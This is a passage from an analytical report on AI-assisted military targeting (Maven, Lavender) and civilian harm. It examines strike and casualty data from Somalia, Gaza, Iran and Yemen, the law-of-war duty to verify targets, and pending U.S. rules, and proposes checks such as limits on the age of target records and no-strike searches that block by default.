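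A map check might well have flagged the Minab school, since the school appeared in a public business listing. But if CNN is right, the military's systems had already produced a warning about this target, and nobody acted on it. A second alert would have helped only if someone had to resolve it before the strike could go ahead.

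## Has machine recognition reduced civilian harm so far?

The public figures give no sign that machine recognition has reduced civilian harm, and they are too rough to show that it has increased it. A single strike can show how the checks fail, but measuring the software's overall effect requires knowing how many strikes a force carried out with and without it, and how many civilians died in each group of strikes. No armed force appears to have published these totals.

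### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from Somalia, where U.S. forces began using Maven's recognition models at Baledogle air base in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged U.S. strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The strike and death counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the version in The Intercept.

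| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged U.S. strikes | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about × 1.4 |

Total deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the deaths per strike, so the threefold rise splits into two factors:

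79/25 = (153/64) × (0.516/0.391) ≈ 2.4 × 1.3

At the old rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher rate accounts for roughly 19.

The higher rate could be due to chance, because the numbers are small. One in seven of the earlier strikes is about nine, and one in five of the later ones is about 31. If the real risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time, but chance cannot plausibly explain the rise in the number of strikes.

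Airwars counts alleged strikes, some of which other forces may have carried out, and its death figures are minimums. The Intercept (2020) reported that, as of February 2020, U.S. Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child, from more than a decade of operations in Somalia. The command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that U.S. and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

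### Why the comparison can't convict the software

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders there had needed near certainty before a strike that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. U.S. forces also came to rely more on private contractors.

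Looser rules could produce the whole pattern without any software. Commanders would strike more often, and the added targets would be doubtful ones that the old rules excluded, so deaths per strike would probably rise too.

Later events suggest the rules matter a great deal. Trump lifted restrictions again after he returned to office, and U.S. forces carried out 124 strikes in Somalia in 2025. That was more than under Biden, Obama and George W. Bush combined, according to DeCamp's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). Maven had reached the country seven years earlier, so its arrival can't explain the jump, though newer versions may have helped staff sustain the pace.

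It is also unclear how much anyone used the software in the first two years. Manson recounts that the drone analysts in Somalia soon gave up on its flickering boxes, and it could not have caused or prevented deaths while they ignored it. Shabibi's comparison measures what happened after Maven arrived, and the results may be quite different for periods when people relied on it.

Airwars' records might allow a somewhat better test. If deaths per strike had already risen in the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival, the rule change would be the more likely cause. But that period was short, so the result would depend on a handful of strikes.

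Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair reading of the figures. This claim is more modest than readers might expect from the Intercept headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. It also concerns first-generation models, whose accuracy sometimes fell below 10 percent in new terrain, according to Manson, so it is weak evidence about the versions in use today.

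### Gaza and Iran

There is even less evidence from Gaza. At one stage Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), but no public record shows which strikes began with a name on that list. Gaza's health ministry does not separate civilians from fighters in its death toll. Israel also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each target during the same war, so even a perfect count could not separate the effect of machine recognition from the effect of that change, the same problem as in Somalia.

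The many figures for the 2026 Iran campaign use different units. Klare cites the White House's total of more than 13,000 targets. Admiral Cooper told senators in May about "more than 13,000 strikes", according to the transcript in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, quotes him as saying "13,629 munitions". One target may take several munitions. If the average target took two, 13,629 munitions would mean about 6,800 targets, and any rate of harm per target would double.

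The death tolls come mainly from two human rights groups. HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression* gives the count by Human Rights Activists in Iran, which requires at least two independent sources for each entry. Hengaw's *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026) uses the group's own documentation. Amnesty International (2026) cites an official Iranian figure for a longer period.

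| Source | Period in 2026 | Civilians killed | Military killed | Status unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRANA | 28 February to 8 April | at least 1,701 | at least 1,221 | 714 |
| Hengaw | 28 February to 8 April | at least 1,030 | at least 6,620 | none listed |
| Iranian officials, cited by Amnesty International | 28 February to 24 July | at least 1,469 | not given | not given |

The two groups' civilian counts differ by a factor of about 1.7, but the civilian share of the dead differs far more. It is 13.5 percent in Hengaw's data and 47 percent in HRANA's, or 66 percent if everyone of unknown status was a civilian. Most of the gap comes from the groups' different counts of military deaths, which Hengaw accuses Iran of concealing. People can therefore cite these figures to call the campaign either precise or indiscriminate.

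Hengaw's civilian total may also be low. When Hengaw published the figure, it had confirmed the identities of only 48 of the pupils killed at Minab, and Airwars later counted more than 120 children among the dead. All three totals combine U.S. and Israeli attacks, and Israel has its own targeting software, so none of them isolates Maven's effect.

Cooper, of Central Command, told the Senate that he knew of one civilian casualty incident in the campaign, while Airwars had recorded at least 300, according to Miami Herald's *A Top U.S. Commander Dismisses Reports of Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. He conceded that his staff had not investigated any of the incidents that the Times and rights groups had documented, so the command's figure of one incident in 13,600 strikes reflects how much it had looked into.

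It is also unclear how much of the harm in Iran better recognition could have prevented. Airwars' *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), a summary of a joint report with two other groups, lists misidentification and outdated intelligence among the causes, along with poor warnings, explosive weapons in crowded areas and attacks on infrastructure that civilians share with the military. It does not give the number of deaths from each cause. Azmat Khan, who investigated the earlier air wars in Iraq and Syria, said in Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026) that misidentification of civilians was one of the biggest problems she saw again in Iran.

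### The Pentagon's count for 2025

In its own annual count of civilian casualties, the Pentagon found that 153 civilians were killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three strikes on Yemen that April, according to Associated Press' *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (2026). The figures for 2024 were two killed and two injured, according to Dunya News' *US strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians, wounded 243 in 2025* (2026). The increase doesn't show how software affected civilian harm, because the United States fought an intense bombing campaign in Yemen in 2025, and a bigger campaign usually kills more civilians.

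The strike on the Ras Isa oil port caused 80 of the 153 acknowledged deaths. Central Command said it attacked the port to cut off the Houthis' fuel and revenue, so it apparently knew what it was striking. If so, the deaths followed from a judgement about acceptable harm, and a better recognition model would not have prevented them.

The count is also incomplete. It leaves out deaths in U.S. strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). It apparently includes no one killed in the 124 strikes in Somalia. For the Yemen campaign alone, Airwars recorded somewhat more than 250 civilian deaths.

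### The case that the software saves lives

The best argument for the software starts from the causes of past mistakes. Lewis and Ilachinski studied thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find the specific ways harm came about, and based their proposals on them. In one incident, a pilot linked a report of a threat to the wrong place and attacked civilians and friendly forces. A program that compared the aimpoint with the reported position might well have caught the mistake.

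Defenders can add that published casualty figures don't show whether dismissing a target spared civilians. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then headed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield".

HRANA's figures for Iran show 1,701 civilian deaths over 12,798 recorded attacks, or 0.13 per attack, about a quarter of the rate in Somalia after Maven arrived. But a lower rate in Iran would be likely with or without Maven, because the targets were very different. The White House list includes more than 1,500 air-defence targets, many of which probably had few civilians nearby, whereas U.S. forces in Somalia mostly hunted members of armed groups. The groups that compiled the figures also count attacks differently.

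None of these defenders cites a measured fall in civilian deaths. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the company's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians, but the published reply contains no figures. Palantir and the Pentagon both declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Palantir has been more specific about output, with its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, saying that AI let U.S. forces accomplish more than twice as much per day of strikes with far fewer analysts (International Business Times, *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*).

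### Fewer errors per strike, more deaths

An increase in strikes can outweigh a real improvement in accuracy. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes, 4 percent of them hit a wrong target, and each mistake kills ten people. That is 40 mistakes and 400 deaths. If software then halves the error rate to 2 percent but also helps the force carry out 3,000 strikes, there are 60 mistakes and 600 deaths. An engineer's report that the error rate had halved and a monitoring group's report that wrongful deaths had risen by half could both be true.

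If the number of strikes rises by a factor of *k*, deaths per strike must fall to 1/*k* of the old rate to keep total deaths level. In Somalia, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 percent, from 0.39 to 0.16, but they rose.

The added strikes may also be riskier than the first ones. Planners tend to start with the clearest targets, so a force that works further down its list will reach targets that are backed by weaker evidence and closer to civilians. Its error rate could rise even as the software improves.

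The volume effect is smaller if the software only helps a force strike a fixed list of targets sooner. Bombing the same 5,000 sites in two weeks instead of ten does no more harm in total, apart from the mistakes that haste causes, and a shorter war might spare civilians in other ways. The Iran war does not fit this case very well. After three weeks U.S. forces were still hitting 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate that Al-Monitor cites, and fighting resumed after the April ceasefire. But nobody outside the military knows how many of those targets would have been on the list without Maven.

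### What a fair comparison would need

Judging whether machine recognition has reduced civilian harm requires an estimate, still missing, of what the same force would have struck under the same rules without the software. Hudson, writing for Foreign Policy in Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 U.S. strikes in Iran. If he is right, there are hardly any unassisted strikes there to compare them with. Strikes from earlier years could be more useful, because some commands had Maven before others did.

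The military may not know which of its strikes used machine recognition. In February 2024 U.S. forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped to identify them. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Asked about his death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the targeting technology.

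A useful strike record would state whether the software proposed the target, ranked it or only displayed it, and which version of the model was running. Democrats in Congress have asked the Pentagon similar questions about Iran, including at what point a person reviewed the software's output, according to TechFinitive's *Is the military’s use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*. Researchers would also need to know the rules in force, the type of target, the time available for checks and the number of people living nearby, so that they didn't compare strikes on radar sites with strikes on apartment blocks. Death counts would have to come from investigators who did not depend on the attacker's own footage. Researchers would also need records of rejected targets to estimate any lives saved.

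To detect a fall in the share of harmful strikes from 20 to 15 percent with the usual statistical confidence, researchers would need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without, but Shabibi had 217 in all.

Some of this record-keeping would take little effort. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already labels AI-generated intelligence products with a standard disclosure. If staff copied that label into the strike record, Central Command could at least answer the question about al-Rawi.

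The published record of civilian harm has become thinner. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten officers to one in about a year, although Cooper says the others, now in new posts, still help to prevent civilian deaths. Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Extending the Somalia comparison to the 104 strikes of 2026 will therefore require outside counts.

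## What do law and military policy require of those who rely on these systems?

The law of war requires people to verify targets, and they cannot pass that duty to software. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That includes an officer who approves a target nominated by a machine, and arguably the officer who set the software's threshold months earlier. But the treaty does not specify how much checking is enough, and the Pentagon and Congress are still arguing over what U.S. policy should add.

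### Verifying a machine's nomination

Suppose Maven nominates a building that the records list as an arms depot. A recent satellite image is available, but nobody has opened it, and the commander has hundreds of other targets to approve.

Legal writing on such cases has mostly asked whether the person at the end of the process had enough time or trusted the machine too much. Wolf argues that the duty to verify begins earlier. An attacker decides which classes of people or objects are lawful targets, chooses a method and a set of features for recognising them, applies the method, and then locates each target. A mistake at any of these stages can kill civilians, so Wolf would require every feasible precaution at each one.

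He gives the example of planners who establish that a factory is a military objective, then order pilots to bomb it from too high to tell it from nearby civilian factories. If the duty covered only the first decision, an attack could lawfully hit the wrong factory through careless identification. The ICTY supports his reading, saying that a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system" and also direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets.

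Israel has replied that its staff verify targets as they would without the software. That could be a good answer, because a strong later check can make up for a weak earlier one, but it fails if both checks rely on the same record.

Lawyers usually define "feasible" as practicable, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. For example, a slower calculation that halves the number of false positives would remove 100 mistakes if 200 of 1,000 nominations were wrong. If only ten were wrong, it would remove five, and the same delay may no longer be justified.

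Lives and delays have no common unit, so this test won't settle close cases. It does show what a commander should compare, but an average error rate can be misleading in that comparison. In another of Wolf's examples, about 99 percent of the people a strict rule selects are real targets, but the rule finds only half of all real targets. If there are 1,000 real targets, it lists about 505 people, five of them wrongly. Suppose a looser rule finds 800 of the targets and is right 90 percent of the time. It lists about 889 people, 89 of them wrongly. Of the 384 people the looser rule adds, 84 are not targets, or more than one in five. A commander who looked only at the overall figure of 90 percent would not see how much weaker the evidence was for the people added.

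### When the attacker chose the haste

The Joint Chiefs of Staff judge feasibility by what is practicable at the time. On a narrow reading of that standard, an officer who can do very little in three minutes per target complies with the law by doing only that much.

Wolf's argument leads to a different result, because someone chose a method that left three minutes. He treats the choice between a slower and a faster method as a stage with its own duty to take precautions. If the slower method is more accurate, which he does not assume, the attacker needs a military reason for not using it. The attacker has such a reason when the target is a rocket launcher that will disappear into a tunnel, but usually not when it is a depot that has been in the records for ten years, since an hour's delay would make almost no difference.

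Schmitt's approach gives commanders more discretion, because he accepts greater uncertainty for more valuable targets. Speed can also have military value, if hitting air defences and launchers on the first day prevents them from firing on the second. This is a serious argument for striking those targets quickly, but it doesn't justify rushing a strike on the depot. Schmitt also wants more certainty where a mistake would harm more civilians, so he and Wolf might well agree about a building in a town.

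The U.S. government has presented the speed as an achievement. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's digital and AI chief made in June for a lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He said xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped U.S. forces attack 2,000 separate targets in four days of the Iran war. After that, it would be hard to describe the pace as outside the government's control.

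### Does a commander have to know the error rate?

Wolf would measure false positives first, but the legally important figure is the error rate after human review. If 20 percent of the targets a system nominates are wrong, and reviewers catch half of those errors without rejecting any valid targets, about 11 percent of the approved targets are still wrong. Wolf thinks an extremely high error rate could make the attacks indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, if reviewers don't correct it.

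One objection is that armed forces have rarely measured the error rates of human analysts, and few lawyers have called their strikes unlawful for that reason. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act suggests a way to deal with this. It would let the defense secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate were no higher than that of trained people doing similar work, which would require measuring both. The Senate's defense bill adopted the ban without the waiver, which makes the ban stricter but also seems to remove the requirement to compare error rates.

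A commander could reasonably be expected to know whether anyone had tested the software on this kind of target in this kind of place, and roughly how it did, but not the false-positive rate for every sensor and type of terrain. The duty to run the test belongs more naturally to the people who field the system. Even this standard may be hard to meet at present. A commander who doesn't know that software nominated a target has no reason to ask about the software's errors, and Central Command could not say whether AI had contributed to a particular strike in 2024.

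### When an available check goes unused

Article 57 governs what attackers do, whatever the result. A force can take every feasible precaution and still hit a school. Failing to use a feasible check is a breach even if no one is hurt.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 buildings on a target list are really civilian, and that a wrong strike kills ten people on average. Comparing each building with a recent image takes ten minutes and catches half of the mistakes. Checking the whole list takes about 167 hours of analysts' time and saves about 100 lives, or one life for every hour and 40 minutes of work. A force with enough analysts could hardly call that infeasible for targets that cannot move.

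The harder cases involve many checks. Each may be feasible alone, but a force that ran all of them on every target might never finish. A fair judgement would therefore ask whether the force had a sensible way of deciding which checks to run, although a court looking back at a disaster will naturally focus on the one check that would have prevented it. Skipping an image comparison is much easier to defend for an isolated radar than for a building whose record carried a warning.

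### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of weapons. A missile that recognises its own targets clearly needs such a review. Lawyers disagree about whether Maven, which does not fire weapons, needs one.

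On a narrow reading, the duty to review weapons does not cover decision-support software. The software is closer to a map or a radio, which states have not generally reviewed as weapons, and a duty to review every program that informs a strike would extend to spreadsheets. On a broader reading, the duty covers the software because it is part of a method of warfare. Wolf uses that term for classifying people by combined features and having operators review the results, though his article is mainly about the duty to verify.

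The broader reading makes more sense for software that nominates or ranks targets, because its error rate partly determines who will be attacked. Under that reading, a lawyer could review the software and its human reviewers together, at the threshold and pace commanders intended to use. One review would not be enough, because engineers revise Maven often and a legal opinion on one version may not apply to later ones.

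Blanchard and Bruun explain why states have paid more attention to autonomous weapons than to decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack without anyone's approval, whereas a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on its mistake. But autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase of targeting, while decision-support systems can introduce errors in several phases.

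### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) says that people also disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

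The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that point out possible targets to an operator. But it applies to weapon systems, and a platform that proposes a building as a target for a separately launched Tomahawk is not clearly part of one. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that extending the directive to planning software would be a "big change" (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*), which suggests that the directive does little to govern such software now.

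Other recent policy has mostly encouraged wider use of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for faster adoption and for contracts that allow any lawful use of a model. The next month, the Pentagon rejected the safeguards Anthropic had proposed for its contract, Anthropic objected, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. If a contract permits every lawful use, the law becomes the main outside limit on how the Pentagon uses the model, so the loose definition of "feasible" matters a good deal.

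In June, President Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the guidance that followed two months later.

### The civilian-harm programme

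The Pentagon's most relevant policy for decision-support systems may be its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022, which is not specifically about AI. A formal instruction followed in December 2023. The plan was meant to help commanders understand who lived near a target, prevent harm, investigate incidents and learn from them. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that it called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack. These measures apply whether a person or a program proposed the target.

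Allam writes that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, while Just Security says the policies are intact on paper but have lost most of their resources. The two accounts are close in practice, because the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence kept only nine of its 40 staff and Central Command's team only one of its ten. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, relays a report that the center's remaining staff may not investigate the Minab strike or other major incidents. When Airwars tried to submit evidence of casualties to Southern Command, which runs the U.S. strikes on boats, the command replied that it lacked the infrastructure to handle it.

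The cuts raise the same legal problem as the haste. Nine people can check less than 40 people can, so fewer precautions are practicable on the day of a strike. But the Pentagon chose to cut the staff to nine, and the 31 lost posts cost very little compared with a defence bill of $1.15 trillion. Under Wolf's approach, a government would need to show that it had a better military use for those people. The cuts don't prove that any particular strike was unlawful, since other staff may have done the same checks.

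### What Congress may add

The annual National Defense Authorization Act sets much of U.S. defence policy. The 2026 act already requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI. The two bills for 2027 go further.

The House bill is clearer about decision support. Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, to cover AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The section names target development and weaponeering, so it would plainly cover Maven. The summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* lists requirements for testing, human involvement, auditability and rapid revalidation, but leaves the Pentagon to decide how strict they should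 be. Another section would create a programme for reporting AI incidents.

The Senate committee's bill is more detailed, and its Section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. Commanders would have to be able to supervise the system, stop it and understand the circumstances in which they were using it. The Pentagon would sort systems into two risk tiers, review them before fielding, record their target-selection data and logic, and keep a repository of failures. It would also train people to question or override the system's output. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would block removing humans from the "kill chain".

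These rules would probably make the software's mistakes easier to find afterwards, but they would do less to improve the conditions in which people review its nominations. Just Security points out that none of the Senate proposals specifies how much time or independent information a reviewer needs, or systematically requires an assessment of the harm that an AI system could cause civilians. An officer who approved a target in 20 seconds could satisfy a rule that requires a human decision. The bill also gives important work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds.

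Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight by Congress but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen the restrictions as the software improves. His concern is reasonable for rules that ban a technique outright, but weaker for a requirement to test each version, because better software would pass the test.

None of these sections is law yet. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate committee had already approved its own version by 18 to 9. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the committee's text in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Negotiators from the two chambers have to agree on a single bill, and they can drop any of these sections.

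### Rules outside the United States

The main UN talks, held in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons, are about autonomous weapons. Their mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's 2026 review conference. Decision-support systems do not fit easily into talks about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that states could add these systems to the existing talks, start a separate process or take no specific approach. A separate process would suit the subject better, but governments could also spend years in it without reaching agreement.

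The UN General Assembly has begun to consider military AI more broadly, and the Red Cross made a submission on it in 2025. Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the Red Cross recommended reviews after operations, and re-testing or suspending a system if doubts arose about its reliability, safety or legal compliance. Hudson points out that U.S. policy has no such trigger, so a strike that kills many civilians does not automatically pause the software involved. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits the allies to principles such as reliability and traceability, but doesn't set an acceptable error rate or a minimum review time.

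### Who answers for a wrongful strike

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. If a strike was unlawful, the United States can't escape responsibility by blaming Palantir's software or an old record, even if nobody identifies which officer made the mistake.

Individual guilt is much harder to establish. If an analyst trusts the database, a validator trusts the analyst, a lawyer trusts the validator and a commander trusts all three, each may honestly and even reasonably believe that someone earlier confirmed what the building was. The force has then failed to do everything feasible, but perhaps nobody has committed a crime, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or on some views recklessness. Command responsibility doesn't solve this problem, because it makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and here there may be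 none. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Air Force inspector general similarly found a series of errors but no violation of the law.

Relying on a colleague's work is harder to excuse once a person has reason to doubt it. A commander who sees that a record is ten years old and approves the strike anyway is more culpable than one who never sees the date. This could give officers a reason to prefer software that shows them less. A duty to ask about a record's age and origin would reduce that incentive, because officers would also be at fault for not asking.

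Senator Adam Schiff has proposed that the Pentagon designate an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, and section 1653 of the Senate bill would require a clear human chain of command. This would at least prevent everyone from blaming someone else. But the designated officer could become a scapegoat if they see only a final recommendation and have no time to examine it. Clark notes that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another's work, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its result.

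It would be fairer to hold each person responsible for a specific check, such as verifying the age of the record or searching the no-strike list, and the commander for confirming that every check was done. Investigators would then need a record of who did what. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, but Just Security finds that the Senate proposals give little guidance on what those records must contain. A log showing that an officer clicked "approve" would identify the officer but not show whether a warning was on the screen at the time.

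## How could the checks be made reliable again?

Most of the proposed fixes would prevent staff from skipping required steps unnoticed. Each one takes analysts' time, and some would let real targets escape. Armed forces have published almost no tests of these measures, so much of the evidence comes from past failures and from medicine.

### A halt for old records

An age limit on target records would address the apparent failure at Minab, where the record was about ten years out of date. Each record would show when someone last confirmed the building's use. If that date was older than the limit, the nomination would stop until an analyst had examined a recent image and entered a finding.

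Both U.S. target databases already carried warnings to update the Iranian records before using them, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. But senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", two sources told CNN's Zachary Cohen (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*). Overriding a halt would therefore have to be harder than clicking past a warning. It could require a written reason from a named officer at a higher headquarters, who is not under pressure to supply targets.

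To see how much the limit matters, suppose one in 500 military buildings passes into civilian use each year. Among 1,000 records that staff last confirmed ten years ago, about 20 would now describe civilian buildings. Among 1,000 confirmed 90 days ago, the expected number is about 0.5. The limit has to be measured from the date staff last confirmed the building's function, because people can review a building without updating its record, as The Decoder reports they did several times with the Minab building.

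At ten minutes per comparison, checking 1,000 fixed targets would take 21 analysts an eight-hour shift. The limit on the age of intelligence would hardly slow an attack on a launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel, because the sighting is only minutes old.

### Confirmation from a separate source

A new date on a record does not make it more reliable if the analyst checked the record against a copy of itself. A second rule would therefore require checking each record against at least one source that shares no data with it. The software could help by tracing where each entry came from and counting entries with the same origin as one.

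Comparing target records with imagery is already partly existing practice. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* cites a New York Times report that officers are expected to consult imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency when the Defense Intelligence Agency's information is out of date. Albergotti points out that without such a comparison, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the Minab record. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main target database.

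Linking the databases could take years. It would be quicker to require target vetting, which is now optional, for fixed targets in populated areas. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it. Compulsory vetting would give the agencies more work and delay strikes on some real targets. If one in ten of 800 genuine depots had no second source, strikes on 80 of them would have to wait.

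Since Minab, the U.S. military has reportedly made dozens of changes to Maven so that it flags inconsistent intelligence. But Maven still can't correct the underlying databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

### A no-strike check that blocks by default

A search can return nothing because the list never loaded or the coordinates were wrong, and an operator can easily mistake that empty result for clearance. If the check blocked by default, the aimpoint would stay locked until the system had recorded a search of a current list for the place where the weapon would land.

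In the Kunduz attack, this rule would have given the crew two reasons to hold fire, because the gunship had no list on board and nobody matched the crew's coordinates to the list at headquarters. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check meets part of the rule, since Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that operators must run it. A command would also need to specify a minimum search radius and a minimum set of data.

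If the search blocked 60 of 1,000 targets and each took 20 minutes to resolve, staff would need 20 hours. Troops under fire can't wait 20 minutes, so the officer on the scene would need a way to override the block immediately by radio. Someone might well have used that override at Kunduz, where headquarters believed that troops needed protection. Blocking by default also wouldn't protect a school missing from the list, unless staff treated an empty result in a town as unresolved and checked another source.

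### A model that may answer "unknown"

Engineers can let a model return "unknown" instead of a category when the image is unfamiliar or two categories score about equally.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 objects and gets 100 wrong. If it instead returns "unknown" for the 200 least certain, and 70 of the mistakes are among them, 30 mistakes remain in 800 answers. The error rate falls from 10 percent to under 4 percent. People must then examine the 200 objects, 130 of which the model would have labelled correctly. The method fails if the model gives its wrong labels high confidence, as happened when the Air Force tested an experimental program with a new sensor angle.

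### Looking first, with enough time

To reduce automation bias, a reviewer could study the image and write down what it shows before seeing the software's answer. If the reviewer and the software disagreed, another person would decide. The experiments on reliance suggest that this works better when reviewers can return to the evidence, so the image has to stay on the screen. The main drawback is that someone must examine every nomination properly, which takes up much of the time the software was meant to save.

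A minimum review time would protect that work from a rush of targets. The command would fix the time per target and let the number of reviewers set the daily limit:

daily limit = reviewers × minutes each can work / (minutes per review × reviews per target)

If each target needs two separate 15-minute reviews, 30 reviewers with six hours each for reviewing can handle at most 30 × 360 / (15 × 2) = 360 targets a day. A commander who wanted 1,000 a day would need 84 reviewers. With fewer, the queue would grow, but each review would still take 15 minutes.

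袁 relays CNN's account that before the Iran war, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets, and analysts had time to update only the most important ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Buildings lower on the list received the least checking, although strikes on them could most easily have been delayed.

A time limit cannot make anyone pay attention, however. A reviewer can open a file, look away for 15 minutes and approve it.

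### Planted errors

Supervisors can measure how attentive reviewers are by slipping known mistakes into the queue, such as a school recorded as a depot, and counting how many they reject. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags.

If reviewers reject 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 71 and 87 percent. The audit also gives a rough estimate of the real errors that got through. If reviewers correctly rejected 40 real nominations in the same period, then:

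missed errors = 40 × (1 − 0.8) / 0.8 = 10

Testing reviewers with planted errors works only if those errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Invented mistakes tend to be too obvious, so supervisors would do better to copy past cases such as the Belgrade embassy or the Minab school. If reviewers caught less than a set share of the planted errors, the command could lengthen the minimum review time, which would then be based on a measurement rather than a guess.

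Reviewing 100 planted errors takes 24 hours of work at 14.4 minutes per target. A more serious problem is that a planted target could reach a pilot. Supervisors could prevent this by running the audit on a copy of the system with no link to weapons, but reviewers who recognise a drill will check more carefully than usual. No armed force appears to have published the results of such an audit.

### What breast screening shows

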